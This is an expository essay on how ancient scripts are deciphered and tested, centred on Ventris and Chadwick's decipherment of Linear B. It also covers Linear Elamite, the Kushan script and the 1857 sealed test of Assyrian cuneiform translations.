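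Scribes separated the words on the tablets with small vertical strokes, and each word has two to eight signs. The words use about 89 different signs, which suggests a syllabary. It had to be a simple one, with signs for syllables like *ka* and *no* but none for a syllable like the English word *strength*. Even counting the signs was hard, because the same sign written by two scribes can look like two different signs. The American scholar Emmett Bennett published the first reliable list in 1951.

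Other signs stood alone in front of numerals. Many were recognisable pictures of men, women, horses or pots, and were evidently ideograms. Readers could therefore tell that nearly all the tablets were lists or accounts. They could also identify the word for "total" from the sums, as in Linear A.

The position of signs within words was also informative. A word that begins with a vowel needs a sign for that vowel alone. Inside a word, most vowels follow a consonant and so belong to a sign like *ka*. Signs for plain vowels should therefore be common at the beginning of words and rare elsewhere. The Linear B signs that specialists number 08 and 38 fit this pattern closely. Evans had noticed how often 08 began a word, but he thought it looked like a double axe and marked religious terms. He had not checked how often the sign appeared in other positions.

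### Kober's word families

The American classicist Alice Kober wanted to learn what kind of language the tablets recorded before guessing at any sounds. In the 1940s she showed that the word for "total" had two forms, one for men and certain male animals, the other for women and female animals. The language therefore distinguished genders. She also found sets of three related words, which her successors nicknamed "Kober's triplets". Each set has a short form and two longer ones:

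| Set | Short form | Longer form | Longer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 08-73-30-**12** | 08-73-30-**41**-36 | 08-73-30-**41**-57 |
| B | 70-52-**12** | 70-52-**41**-36 | 70-52-**41**-57 |
| C | 03-28-**05** | 03-28-**37**-36 | 03-28-**37**-57 |

In sets A and B, the longer forms add something to the short one and also replace sign 12 with sign 41. Latin shows why this might happen. The word for "master" has the forms *dominus*, *domini* and *domino*, in which the stem *domin-* stays the same and the ending changes. A syllabary cannot write the final *n* of the stem on its own, so a single sign has to represent both the *n* and the vowel that follows. A scribe would need three signs, *nu*, *ni* and *no*, all with the same consonant.

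By this reasoning, signs 12 and 41 probably share a consonant but have different vowels, as do signs 05 and 37. Kober could infer this without knowing any of the sounds. In 1948 she published a table showing which of ten signs shared a consonant and which shared a vowel.

### Ventris's grid

Ventris collected many more links of this kind. In August 1951 he listed 159 words from the tablets of Pylos, on the Greek mainland, whose endings seemed to change in this way. He also used variant spellings to find signs that might sound alike. In one name, for example, a scribe had written sign 38 and corrected it to 28, which suggested that the two had similar sounds. Pairs of masculine and feminine words provided a third kind of link. If all the masculine words have one ending and all the feminine words another, their final signs fall into two groups, and the signs in each group share a vowel.

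He arranged the signs in a grid, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel. By late September 1951 it had 15 rows and 5 columns and held about 50 signs. If the arrangement was right, identifying about 20 sounds would be enough to read all the signs in it.

Here is a small part of the grid worked through in full. The steps use links that Ventris had, but in a tidier order than he found them.

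1. Signs 12 and 41 share a consonant, because they alternate at the end of the same stem. So do 05 and 37.
2. Signs 12 and 05 both end the short forms. If those forms have the same ending, the two signs share a vowel. Signs 41 and 37 both come before 36 and 57, so they probably share another vowel.
3. The word for "total" is 05-12 with men and 05-31 with women. Sign 31 therefore belongs in the same row as 12, but in a new column for feminine endings.
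4. If the longer forms in the triplets are masculine and feminine, 36 and 57 share a consonant. The words for "boy" and "girl", 70-42 and 70-54, similarly link 42 and 54. In each pair the masculine sign goes in the column of 12 and the feminine sign in the column of 31.
5. Other changes of ending put 52, 30 and 06 in one row, each in a different column.

| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 | Vowel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
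| **Consonant 1** | 12 | 41 | 31 |
| **Consonant 2** | 05 | 37 | |
| **Consonant 3** | 36 | | 57 |
| **Consonant 4** | 42 | | 54 |
| **Consonant 5** | 52 | 30 | 06 |

The twelve signs now depend on only eight unknown sounds, five consonants and three vowels. This leaves an interpreter much less freedom, because any guess about one sign affects every other sign in its row and column.

In a working paper of 1 June 1952, Ventris tried assigning sounds to some Linear B signs. He took 08 to be *a* because it was so common at the beginning of words. He took 06 to be *na* and 37 to be *ti* because they resembled signs with those values in the later syllabary of Cyprus. Resemblance is usually poor evidence. The Oxford scholar John Myres had matched 32 Linear B signs to Cypriot ones, and only 11 of his values turned out to be right or nearly right. But the grid made Ventris's guesses testable, because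 each one also partly determined the values of other signs. If 06 is *na*, then consonant 5 is *n* and vowel 3 is *a*. If 37 is *ti*, then consonant 2 is *t* and vowel 2 is *i*. Sign 30, which the grid places at consonant 5 and vowel 2, then has to be *ni*.

Ventris also suspected that Kober's triplets were place names and the adjectives formed from them, like *Athens* and *Athenian*. They appeared as headings in lists of many different goods, often in a fixed order, as town names did in accounts from Ugarit in Syria. Tablets from Knossos would probably mention its harbour, Amnisos, which Homer names. A syllabary has to split *mn* with an extra vowel, so the name should look something like *a-mi-ni-so*. The short form in set A, 08-73-30-12, now read *a-?i-ni-?*, since the full grid had 73 in the same column as 30. It was the only word in the tablets that fitted. If it is Amnisos, 73 is *mi*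 and 12 is *so*, which makes consonant 1 *s* and vowel 1 *o*.

It follows, with no further guesses, that sign 41 is *si*, 31 is *sa*, 05 is *to* and 52 is *no*. The full grid also had 70 in the *o* column, so set B becomes *?o-no-so*, which is Knossos, *ko-no-so*. Ventris proposed Tulissos as a third town but marked it as less certain. Set C reads *?-?-to* and fits Phaistos, *pa-i-to*, although one known sign out of three would be weak evidence by itself.

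Two consonants are left. The adjectives from Amnisos end in *-si-?o* and *-si-?a*, and the words for "boy" and "girl" are *ko-?o* and *ko-?a*. Greek has an answer to both. It forms adjectives like *Amnisios* and *Amnisia*, in which a *y* sound (conventionally written *j*) naturally arises between the *i* and the next vowel. Its words for "boy" and "girl" go back to *korwos* and *korwa*. So consonant 3 is *j* and consonant 4 is *w*:

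| | o | i | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s** | 12 *so* | 41 *si* | 31 *sa* |
| **t** | 05 *to* | 37 *ti* | |
| **j** | 36 *jo* | | 57 *ja* |
| **w** | 42 *wo* | | 54 *wa* |
| **n** | 52 *no* | 30 *ni* | 06 *na* |

The best evidence for Greek in this small grid is the word for "total". It reads *to-so* with men and *to-sa* with women, and *tossos* is Greek for "so much". The sounds were already fixed by the place name and the Cypriot signs, and the meaning by the arithmetic on the tablets, so Ventris could not adjust either to fit Greek.

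The grid also contained mistakes, and assigning sounds to the signs exposed one of them. Ventris had put signs 10, 42 and 75 in one row because they alternated at the end of the same nouns, and he had placed 10 in the *o* column. Once he read 42 as *wo*, sign 10 could not also be *wo*. If it was the plain vowel *u*, the nouns ended in *-e-u*, *-e-wo* and *-e-we*, much like early Greek nouns in *-eus*.

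### Greek and its spelling rules

Ventris had favoured a language related to Etruscan since 1940, when he wrote that the Greek theory required "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility". Evans had taught that the rulers of Knossos were not Greeks, and few archaeologists dared to disagree. Evans had noticed that a word beside a picture of a foal could be read *po-lo* with Cypriot values, and that the Greek for "foal" is *polos*, but he rejected the reading. Ventris introduced his paper of June 1952 as "a frivolous digression" and expected the Greek theory to fail. Within weeks he had found so many Greek words that he announced the result on the radio.

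There had also been a linguistic argument against Greek. A great many Greek words end in *s*, and the Cypriot syllabary writes this as a final *se*. Linear B has a sign much like the Cypriot *se*, but it is rare at the end of words, and no other sign shows the expected pattern. The argument was sound only if Linear B followed the Cypriot spelling rules. Ventris and Chadwick concluded that it did not, and in an article of 1953 they set out the rules that their readings required:

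1. Signs distinguish five vowels, but not long vowels from short ones.
2. Scribes write the second part of *au*, *eu* and *ou*: *ka-ke-u* is *khalkeus*, "bronze-smith".
3. They usually omit the second part of *ai*, *ei*, *oi* and *ui*: *po-me* is *poimen*, "shepherd".
4. They write a *j* between *i* and a following vowel, and a *w* after *u*: *i-je-re-ja* is *hiereia*, "priestess".
5. One set of signs serves for *k*, *g* and *kh*, another for *p*, *b* and *ph*, another for *t* and *th*, and another for *r* and *l*. A set transcribed with *q* stands for sounds like *kw*, which later Greek lost.
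6. No sign marks *h*.
7. Scribes omit *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* and *s* at the end of a word or before another consonant: *pa-te* is *pater*, "father".
8. They omit *s* at the beginning of a word before a consonant: *pe-mo* is *spermo*, "seed".
9. They split a consonant from a following *w* with an extra vowel, but usually omit *r* before *w*: *ko-wo* is *korwos*, "boy".
10. They split other groups that begin with a consonant like *k*, *p*, *t* or *d*, usually by repeating the vowel of the next syllable: *ku-ru-so* is *khrusos*, "gold". They treat *mn* in the same way.

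These rules leave a reader a lot of freedom. For example, Ventris and Chadwick read *ka-ko* as *khalkos*, "bronze". The first sign could stand for *ka*, *ga* or *kha*, followed by nothing or by an unwritten *i*, *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* or *s*, which makes 21 possibilities. The second sign has only 15, because Greek words do not end in *l* or *m*. Even without counting long vowels separately, the word could represent 21 × 15 = 315 sequences of sounds. Few of these are Greek words, but *kakos*, "bad", is one, and only the context can exclude it.

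The spelling rules are still better than a list of excuses, because they apply to the whole corpus and most of them follow from one limitation. A syllabary with signs only for vowels and for consonants followed by vowels cannot write a consonant that closes a syllable, so a scribe has to add a vowel or omit the consonant. Linear B scribes omitted the consonants that can end a Greek word, *n*, *r* and *s*, along with the similar *l* and *m*, and added a vowel after most of the others. One early rule, which allowed scribes to omit *w* at the beginning of some words, turned out to be wrong because it relied on mistaken dictionary etymologies. But Chadwick later counted only one of the 65 sign values in the article as completely wrong. Critics still objected that the spelling was too loose, but a newly excavated tablet with pictures of tripods was much harder for them to answer.

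### Linear Elamite

Scribes in southern Iran used Linear Elamite between about 2300 and 1880 BC, and only about forty inscriptions survive. The language was probably Elamite, which scholars knew imperfectly from later cuneiform texts. A few monuments from the city of Susa carry inscriptions in both Linear Elamite and Akkadian. Although the two texts are not exact translations of each other, scholars used them to identify the name of the god Inshushinak early in the twentieth century. Progress then stopped because they had no more names to work with.

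François Desset and four colleagues, in *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing* (2022), started from a group of inscribed silver beakers that had become available a few years earlier. Kings from the same period as the beakers had left cuneiform inscriptions with standard formulas, so the team knew what sort of names and titles to expect. One sequence of four signs on the beakers ended in two identical signs, which matched the repeated syllable at the end of King Shilhaha's name. The team derived more sound values from the names of another king, Ebarti, and the god Napirisha. They went on to propose values for more than seventy signs, enough to pronounce about 96% of the signs in the surviving texts.

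The beakers came from a private collection, not a recorded excavation, so they could be forgeries. The best evidence against forgery is that the same values also produce Elamite names and words on stones that archaeologists excavated at Susa more than a century ago. A forger could not have achieved this match without already having deciphered the script.

Two of the team's wider claims are harder to establish. One is that Linear Elamite had no ideograms. The other is that it developed from Proto-Elamite, the script of much older accounting tablets, so that signs in those tablets could have had similar sounds. Jacob Dahl, an Oxford specialist in Proto-Elamite, had already argued that the resemblance between the two scripts was superficial. Desset's case for continuity rests largely on similar sign shapes, and such similarities misled many people who tried to read Linear B with Cypriot values.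 As of 2026, the decipherment of Linear Elamite is less settled than that of Linear B. The names are the most secure part of it. The translations are less certain because Elamite has no close relatives to help with unfamiliar words, and the sounds proposed for Proto-Elamite signs are even more doubtful.

### The Kushan script

The Kushan kings ruled from Central Asia to northern India in the first four centuries AD. Several dozen inscriptions in an unread script survive from their territory and its surroundings. In 2022 archaeologists in Tajikistan recorded more of them in the Almosi Gorge, together with an inscription in Bactrian, an Iranian language that Kushan officials usually wrote in Greek letters. The Bactrian inscription named King Wema Taktu. Cribb's *A Kushan royal inscription among the Almosi rock inscriptions* dates him to about AD 90–113. Inscriptions with parallel texts were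 also known from Dasht-i Nawur in Afghanistan, so decipherers could look for the same king's name at both sites.

Bonmann, Halfmann and colleagues (2023), in *A Partial Decipherment of the Unknown Kushan Script*, used the king's name and title as anchors. The Bactrian for "king of kings" is *shaonano shao*, which begins and ends with the word for "king". One passage in the unread script had a matching pattern if the small strokes that mark vowels were ignored. It began with two signs, continued with another sign twice, and ended with the first two again. A nearby group had the same sign on either side of another, which matched the two *t*'s around the *k* in the king's second name, Taktu. From these matches the team proposed values for 15 consonant signs in a script of perhaps 25 to 30, as well as for two combined signs and four vowel marks. They thought the language was a previously unknown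 relative of Bactrian.

The University of Cologne announced that its researchers had decoded the script. The German scholar Harry Falk published a rival decipherment in the same year, based on the same name and title, and argued that the language was Bactrian itself. In 2025 Falk challenged the Cologne team's readings and their claim to have come first, but he also withdrew much of his own interpretation. In *Bactrian in Two Scripts* (2025), Sims-Williams then revised several sign values and agreed with Falk that the language was Bactrian.

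Two members of the original team now accept this. Halfmann, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Bactrian in Issyk-Kushan Script*, reply to Falk that he was right about the language but had not supported the idea with convincing readings. They also set out which results of 2023 they still defend:

| Proposal of 2023 | View of Halfmann and colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Position of the royal titles at Dasht-i Nawur | Correct |
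| *D*, *sh*, *n*, *m*, *t*, *r*, a sign that carries vowels, and two signs of the *k* or *g* type | Correct |
| *W* and *h* | Each has the other's value |
| *B*, *gh* and *s* | Wrong: now *y*, *v* and *p* |
| Vowel marks | Right shapes, wrong sounds |
| An unknown Iranian language | Bactrian |

Svenja Bonmann, the first author in 2023, had not changed her views as far as these colleagues knew.

The first version got the title and the name right but the language wrong. A short phrase from a bilingual fixes only the signs it contains, and related languages may have very similar words for "king". Longer passages that nobody had used to set the sign values are a better guide. At Dasht-i Nawur, the Bactrian text in Greek letters dates the inscription to the year 279. Halfmann and colleagues applied the 2025 sign values to the corresponding part of the unread text, adding a new value for *p* that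 they had worked out in another line. The result was *lu*, *sad*, *avdadi* and *nawu*. The first two match the known Bactrian words for "two" and "hundred", and the others have about the form linguists would expect for "seventy" and "nine". Filip Palunčić had independently reached largely the same reading. Because he had also started from the 2025 values, his agreement supports the reading of the line more than the values themselves.

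Some of the new readings are less secure. The name of the dynasty at Dasht-i Nawur should be *Kushanu*, but the photographs seem to show two strokes under the first sign, which would make it *Kishanu*. The authors suggest that one of the strokes is damage to the rock. They acknowledge that they doubt the stroke mainly because they are confident in the new vowel values, so this word cannot also count as evidence for those values. Better photographs might settle the question.

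As of 2026, scholars can read much of the text in the main royal inscriptions, but several signs still have no assigned value. The two oldest texts, from Issyk in Kazakhstan and Ai Khanum in Afghanistan, make no sense as Bactrian even with the improved values. Halfmann and colleagues tried to read them as an early form of Bactrian but could not. Sims-Williams has suggested that they may record the original language of the Kushan dynasty, in which case part of the 2023 hypothesis could still be correct.

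## How is a proposed decipherment tested?

By November 1952 Ventris and Chadwick had sound values for 65 Linear B signs, a set of spelling rules and a growing list of Greek words. But the words came from the same tablets Ventris had used to work out the values, so a sceptic could suspect that he had fitted one to the other. Emmett Bennett told Ventris that autumn that he himself would probably believe in the decipherment one day and doubt it the next. The obvious way to settle this was to try the values on a text Ventris had never seen.

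### The tripod tablet

Carl Blegen, the American excavator of Pylos, had found more tablets in 1952, but nobody examined them closely until the following spring, after cleaning. In May 1953 he wrote to Ventris that he had tried the new values on some of them. One, which scholars call Ta 641, had drawings of vessels beside the words. "Is coincidence excluded?" he asked. Chadwick printed the whole text, and its entries include these:

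| Words, read with Ventris's values | Drawing and number | Greek interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | Three-legged cauldron, 2 | Two tripods |
| *ti-ri-po* | Three-legged cauldron, 1 | One tripod |
| *qe-to* | Narrow-necked jar, 3 | Uncertain |
| *di-pa me-zo-e qe-to-ro-we* | Vessel with four handles, 1 | Larger vessel, four-eared |
| *di-pa-e me-zo-e ti-ri-o-we-e* | Vessel with three handles, 2 | Two larger vessels, three-eared |
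| *di-pa me-wi-jo qe-to-ro-we* | Vessel with four handles, 1 | Smaller vessel, four-eared |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo ti-ri-jo-we* | Vessel with three handles, 1 | Smaller vessel, three-eared |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo a-no-we* | Vessel with no handles, 1 | Smaller vessel, earless |

Greeks regularly called the handles of a pot its ears. In the words for the handles, *ti-ri-* is *tri-*, "three", and *qe-to-ro-* is an early form of *tetra-*, "four", close to the Latin *quattuor*. The *a-n-* of *a-no-we* is the Greek prefix for "without". Early Greek also had a dual, a form for exactly two of something. The scribe wrote *ti-ri-po-de* and *di-pa-e* where the number is 2, and *ti-ri-po* and *di-pa* where it is 1.

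Some details on the tablet don't fit the decipherment neatly. *Di-pa* should be Homer's *depas*, but the first vowel is *i* instead of *e*, and translators usually take a *depas* to be a cup, though King Nestor's in Homer was so heavy when full that most men could hardly lift it. In the first entry for a four-handled vessel, *me-zo-e* is a dual although the number is 1. Chadwick explains that the scribe was already thinking of the next entry, which lists two vessels. That is plausible, since scribes made similar slips in repeated formulas, but it is still an excuse. The tablet also describes one tripod as having its legs burnt off. Critics asked why anyone would list a useless pot, but other tablets list unserviceable chariot wheels.

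### What the match is worth

Chadwick called the odds against an accidental match astronomical. He gave no calculation, but a rough one is possible with invented figures. The words for the vessels contain five elements: *ti-ri* for "three", *po* for "foot", *qe-to-ro* for "four", *o-we* for "ear" and *a-n* for "without". No two share a sign, so if Ventris's values were wrong, each match would be a separate coincidence.

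1. Suppose that wrong values would still produce something a willing reader could accept as the right Greek element one time in twenty. All five would then match with probability (1/20)⁵, or 1 in 3.2 million.
2. Blegen tried several tablets and naturally wrote about the most striking one. If he had tried a hundred that were equally suitable, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1 in 32,000.
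3. If the values were right, a match was still not certain, because the scribe could have described the pots in other words. Suppose its probability was 1 in 10.
4. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1 ÷ (1/32,000) = 3,200.

A reader who put the odds that the decipherment was correct at 1 to 99 before seeing the tablet should put them at 3,200 to 99, or about 32 to 1, after seeing it.

This result depends heavily on the first assumption. If wrong values would produce an acceptable element one time in five, the ratio falls to about 3 and the tablet is only weak evidence. But one in five is far too high for a three-sign element like *qe-to-ro*. With about 60 possible signs in each position, there are 216,000 possible sequences, and a reader would have to accept 43,200 of them as Greek for "four". It would be better to estimate the rate with a control than to guess it, by shuffling the values among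 the signs, as Packard did for Linear A, and counting how often the resulting words suit the drawings.

### Had Ventris seen it?

The calculation compares the decipherment with coincidence. It does not address the suggestion that Ventris had seen the tablet before he settled the sound values for the signs, because the tablet would then not be evidence kept separate from the work of finding those values.

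That suggestion came from Beattie, the professor of Greek at Edinburgh, who had once taught Chadwick. *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* (Beattie, 1956) had already attacked the whole decipherment. In 1958 he claimed that Ventris must have seen the tablet, or a copy or photograph of it, and chosen sign values to fit it. Blegen replied with dates, which Killen and Morpurgo Davies (2002) set out in a memoir of Chadwick. Ventris had proposed that the script recorded Greek in a working paper dated 1 June 1952. Blegen's team found the tablet in two pieces, on 4 and 10 June. Ventris was not in Greece, lime covered the writing, the pieces stayed in a locked box until late July, and nobody photographed or copied them before 1953.

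Beattie, who never accepted the decipherment, then changed his accusation. In the *Glasgow Herald* in May 1959, he proposed that Ventris had seen a different tablet much like this one and had destroyed it in the hope that another would turn up. Beattie had no evidence for this, and no one could disprove it because the tablet was supposedly gone. Thompson (2019), in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B*, cites a second article by Beattie that week, whose title indicated a comparison with the Piltdown hoax, a famous forgery in the study of human origins.

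Blegen's part was unusual because he controlled the new texts and could have kept them to himself. Tracy (2018), in *The Acceptance of the Greek Solution for Linear B*, uses private letters to describe what Blegen and Sterling Dow of Harvard did to win acceptance for the decipherment in North America.

Further texts turned up in circumstances that make the suspicion hard to sustain. In 1955 Chadwick was sorting weathered fragments in the museum at Iraklion in Crete when he found the left end of a two-line tablet, with half a horse's head at the break. He carried it to the display case that held the tablet with the foal, on which Evans had seen and rejected the word *po-lo*, and found that the pieces joined. The new fragment supplied the first word of each line, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which correspond to the Greek *hippos*, "horse", and *onos*, "ass". The museum's director, Nicholaos Platon, who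 had been sceptical, began to change his mind.

The drawings confirm only part of this, because the scribe drew the asses just like the horses. Chadwick suggested that there was a standard sign for a horse but none for an ass, so the scribe relied on the word to show the difference. The drawing is therefore good evidence that the word means some animal of the horse family, but weaker evidence that it means "ass".

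In the winter of 1957–58, roadworks at Mycenae uncovered ancient foundations, and the excavation that followed produced a list of 24 women. Ventris had died in September 1956, so he could not have used the list to choose his sign values. Those values gave two of the names as *a-re-ka-sa-da-ra* and *te-o-do-ra*, Alexandra and Theodora. Many short sequences of syllables resemble some Greek name, but a wrong set of values would very rarely produce a six-sign sequence as close to a familiar name as *a-re-ka-sa-da-ra* is to Alexandra.

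### Four translators and one king

Researchers can use new texts to test the sounds proposed for signs, which works well when there are pictures to compare with the words. Most inscriptions have no pictures, but researchers can also check whether several people, working separately, get the same meaning from the same text.

In the 1850s many educated people doubted that anyone could read Assyrian cuneiform. Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Henry Rawlinson, a British soldier and diplomat, had done the most to decipher it, and they held that one sign could stand for several syllables. According to *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme* (Torres Torres, 2007), sceptics replied that the Assyrians themselves could never have read such a script.

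In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography, proposed a test by sending the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed translation of a long inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I. He had worked from an early copy of a British Museum lithograph. Rawlinson was also going to publish a translation, and Talbot argued that if other scholars endorsed it afterwards, doubters would attribute their agreement to Rawlinson's authority. He thought an independent version, finished first, would be much better evidence. He wrote in advance that his argument would be stronger or weaker depending on how far the versions agreed.

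The Society asked Rawlinson, Hincks and the German-born orientalist Julius Oppert for sealed translations of the same text. Rawlinson translated all 54 paragraphs, and Talbot did the same apart from passages he found obscure. Hincks had time for 28. Oppert managed 21, working from his own defective copy and writing in English, which was not his best language. Three examiners, including the historian George Grote, opened the packets in May. A fourth, the Sanskrit scholar H. H. Wilson, later went through them paragraph by paragraph. Their reports and the translations, which the Royal Asiatic Society printed side by side in its journal for 1861, allow anyone to repeat the comparison. This is how the four understood the opening of the king's first campaign:

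| Translator | The enemy | What the enemy had done |
|---|---|---|
| Rawlinson | 20,000 Muskayans and five kings | Held Alza and Purukhuz for 50 years without paying tribute; no Assyrian king had dared to fight them |
| Hincks | 20,000 Muskians and five kings | Occupied Alji and Puruluji for 50 years and seized the tribute; no king had dared to fight them |
| Talbot | 20,000 men of the city of Sirki and five kings | Taken the tribute in Alzi and Burulizinash for 50 years; killed the late king in battle |
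| Oppert | 20,000 men of the land of the Moschi and five kings | Reigned over the fifty tribes of Alzi and Burupzi |

The examiners found the agreement "very remarkable", in general sense and often in wording. It was closest between Rawlinson and Hincks, who had studied the script longest. Where the versions differed badly, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful or left it out. In one paragraph Rawlinson, Talbot and Oppert each read the names of 39 countries, and Wilson thought only two or three really differed.

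The translations also plainly contradicted each other. Rawlinson translated *amsi*, the animals the king hunted, as wild buffaloes, Hincks translated it as elephants, and Talbot left it untranslated. Later Assyriologists agree with Hincks. Rawlinson found 300 fugitive heretics where Hincks found 300 fugitive female slaves. Oppert read "fore-part of ships" where Rawlinson read "warlike servants", and Hincks's and Rawlinson's versions of one whole paragraph had nothing in common. Rawlinson called the god of storms Vul, Talbot called him Yem, Hincks Iv and Oppert Ao. Scholars now call him Adad. His name was written with an ideogram, so the translators could tell from the context what kind of god he was but had no good evidence for how to pronounce the name.

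The four had not discussed this inscription with each other, but they had not worked out the script independently. Talbot described the system as that of Hincks and Rawlinson, and Wilson pointed out that the agreement over names was at least partly due to shared sign values. The list of 39 countries is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because people who use the same wrong sign values will misspell names in the same way. The numbers are also little evidence about sounds because, as the examiner Gardner Wilkinson noticed, the Assyrians wrote them as numerals, which a reader can understand without knowing how to say them.

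The narrative is better evidence. In the next episode, Rawlinson, Hincks and Talbot all have the defeated people flee to a city across the Tigris, and the king cross the river to capture it. A wrong table of sounds would have produced few real words of a Semitic language, the family that includes Assyrian and Hebrew. The translators would then have had to invent most of the story, and working separately, they would not have invented the same one. Assyrian kings boasted in predictable ways, so the translators could have guessed some things, but they could hardly have guessed the details of the route.

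Torres Torres dates the Society's official acceptance of the decipherment to 29 May 1857. In the more cautious report he signed that day, Grote certified the agreement between the translations but declined to judge how the decipherers had arrived at their system. Wilson considered the values of the signs almost definitively established, but thought many of the words still needed work.

Linear B was tested in a similar but less formal way. In *Minoan Linear B*, Chadwick (1957) compared three separate accounts of the group of tablets that includes Ta 641, one by Ventris and two by Italian scholars, and found that they largely agreed. All three used Ventris's sound values for the signs, so the same reservation applies.

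### Bilinguals that came too late to help

An ancient translation can show that translators are right in a way that agreement between them cannot. Such a bilingual text is most useful as a test if it is found after the decipherers have finished.

In 1866, 34 years after Champollion's death, the German Egyptologist Richard Lepsius found a stone at Tanis in the Nile delta with a decree of 238 BC, the Canopus Decree, in hieroglyphic, Demotic and Greek. Its hieroglyphic text was complete, while the Rosetta Stone's has lost its beginning, so Egyptologists could read a long text by the methods they already had and check the result against the Greek. The two agreed, even in a passage that adds a day to the calendar every fourth year, which no one would have guessed from the usual contents of royal decrees. Lepsius could see the Greek as he worked, so this was not a blind test like the one in London,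 but he could not change the Greek to fit his reading.

The Caylus vase made it possible to test two decipherments at once. This alabaster jar carries a short text in Egyptian hieroglyphs and three kinds of cuneiform, and the text was published in 1762, when nobody could read any of them. In 1802 the German schoolteacher Georg Friedrich Grotefend began to decipher the simplest kind of cuneiform, Old Persian, from inscriptions at Persepolis. Torres Torres explains that Grotefend noticed that the king in one inscription seemed to name the king in another as his father. He guessed that they were Xerxes and Darius, whom he knew from Greek historians, and derived sound values from their names.

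In the 1820s Champollion read the royal name in the Egyptian text on the vase as Xerxes. The Old Persian text had the same group of signs that Grotefend had taken for Xerxes at Persepolis. Grotefend had used no Egyptian evidence, and Champollion had worked out his first sound values from the names of Greek and Roman rulers of Egypt, so an error in one system would not have produced the same error in the other. The test was not blind, because Champollion knew of Grotefend's proposal. It was also short, and although it confirmed whose name it was, it could not show that Grotefend had every sound right. He had some wrong. He read the name as *kh-sh-h-e-r-sh-e*, while the modern reading is *xa-sha-ya-a-ra-sha-a*, in which most signs stand for a consonant with a vowel.

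### Values that interlock

Linear B has no such late bilingual, and Beattie thought the evidence from the older tablets was circular. He admitted that many words made good sense, but Ventris might have used those words to fix the values of the signs, in which case they could not also confirm the values.

One of Chadwick's two replies was that the Cretan town names had come before the Greek words. He conceded that he and Ventris were partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because their 1953 article had left out the grid and made the town names look like a later check.

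He also replied that the order hardly matters if the same signs recur in enough different words. He explained why with an example adapted from the Oxford philologist Leonard Palmer. A coded message in English contains six words made of three unknown letters, and each word's position shows whether it is a noun, verb or adjective. The first column below gives Chadwick's solution, and the other two give wrong solutions that start from a real English noun.

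| Word in code | X = G, Y = O, Z = D | X = D, Y = O, Z = G | X = T, Y = A, Z = P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun XYZ | GOD | DOG | TAP |
| Noun ZYX | DOG | GOD | PAT |
| Verb XY | GO | DO | TA |
| Verb ZY | DO | GO | PA |
| Adjective XYYZ | GOOD | DOOG | TAAP |
| Adjective YZZ | ODD | OGG | APP |

A decipherer who starts by guessing that XYZ is GOD can no longer count that word as evidence. The other five words are still a test, because the decipherer has nothing left to adjust. A few successes are not enough, since the middle column is right for the first four words and wrong only for the adjectives.

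Linear B has far more signs than this example has letters, so the words overlap less neatly. But suppose that Ventris had used *pa-ka-na* to fix three values, because it stands beside a drawing of a sword and *phasgana* is Greek for "swords". The value *pa* would also have to work in *pa-i-to*, the town of Phaistos, and in *pa-sa*, "all", and *ka* would have to work in *ka-ko*, "bronze". Chadwick listed eleven words, among them "reins", "bakers", "man" and "helmet", that together contain 41 signs but only 14 different values, each occurring at least twice. Even if 14 of those signs had been used to fix the values, the other 27 would be left as checks.

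The checks are looser than in the English example, because the spelling rules allow several readings of each word. Chadwick also picked words that worked. A fair test has to count the failures, and Beattie pointed out that much of the text made no sense.

Chadwick answered with another code word, YXY, which comes out as OGO. This looks wrong unless the reader knows that Ogo is a region of British Somaliland, the subject of the message. But any decipherer could excuse any failure by calling it a name, so he needed a way to identify names without reading them. Many tablets have a word followed by the ideogram for a man or woman and the number 1. If these words were occupations, the same ones would recur more often, so they must be names. Other words that fill the same places in standard formulas must be names as well. Leaving aside damaged words and those with no context, Chadwick reckoned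 that at least 65% were provably names and that the true figure was nearer 75%. The unexplained words therefore count much less against the decipherment, though they are still not evidence for it.

### Seventy syllables to a sign

Beattie's other main objection was that Ventris's spelling rules made the script too vague to write Greek. With long vowels counted separately, a sign like *ka* might represent up to seventy syllables, and a word of three such signs would have 70³, or 343,000, possible readings.

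Chadwick replied that this figure is much too high. Some signs, such as *mi* and *u*, have far fewer readings. The choices also limit each other. In *pa-ka-na*, the unwritten *s* can end the first syllable or begin the second, but a reader cannot count it in both places. Most important, few of the possible readings were real words, and context would usually decide between those that were, such as "bronze" and "bad" for *ka-ko*. English readers use context in the same way to interpret *tow* and *tear*.

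Chadwick also reported a small experiment. He and Ventris had sometimes written each other postcards in Linear B, in imitation Mycenaean Greek, and had understood them. In one, the writer said that he had delivered the book to the printers that day, and gave the place as the bridge of the Cam, meaning Cambridge. This shows that they could communicate a simple message in the script, although their shared work on the book made the message easier to understand.

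The two sides also argued about a single long word. Ventris pointed out that *e-te-wo-ke-re-we-i-jo* gives exactly the expected early form of "son of Eteocles", and that an eight-sign word has 200 billion possible permutations. Beattie retorted that with 200 billion variations anything may happen. Neither remark settles the matter, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many of those sequences a reader would have accepted as Greek. If a million would have passed, the chance of an accidental success is 1 in 200,000 for each eight-sign word. Few words in Linear B are that long, so even with this generous allowance the match is strong evidence. A two-sign word like *i-qo* needs a picture beside it to be nearly as strong.

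Chadwick noted that Beattie's own text of the tripod tablet omitted the numbers after the drawings, so readers could not see that the dual forms agreed with the number 2. It also divided a phrase in the wrong place, which hid a regular Greek participle.

### Forms that linguists had expected

Before anyone could read Linear B, linguists had worked out what some Greek words must have looked like in earlier centuries by comparing the Greek dialects with each other and with related languages. A correct decipherment ought to produce those older forms, and several of them appeared:

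| Meaning | Classical Greek | What linguists had inferred | Linear B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bigger" (plural) | *meizous* | A contraction of a form in *-oes* | *me-zo-e* |
| "fitted" (neuter plural) | *ararota* | An older ending *-woa*, without the *t* | *a-ra-ru-wo-a* |
| "boy" | *kouros* or *koros* | *korwos* | *ko-wo* |

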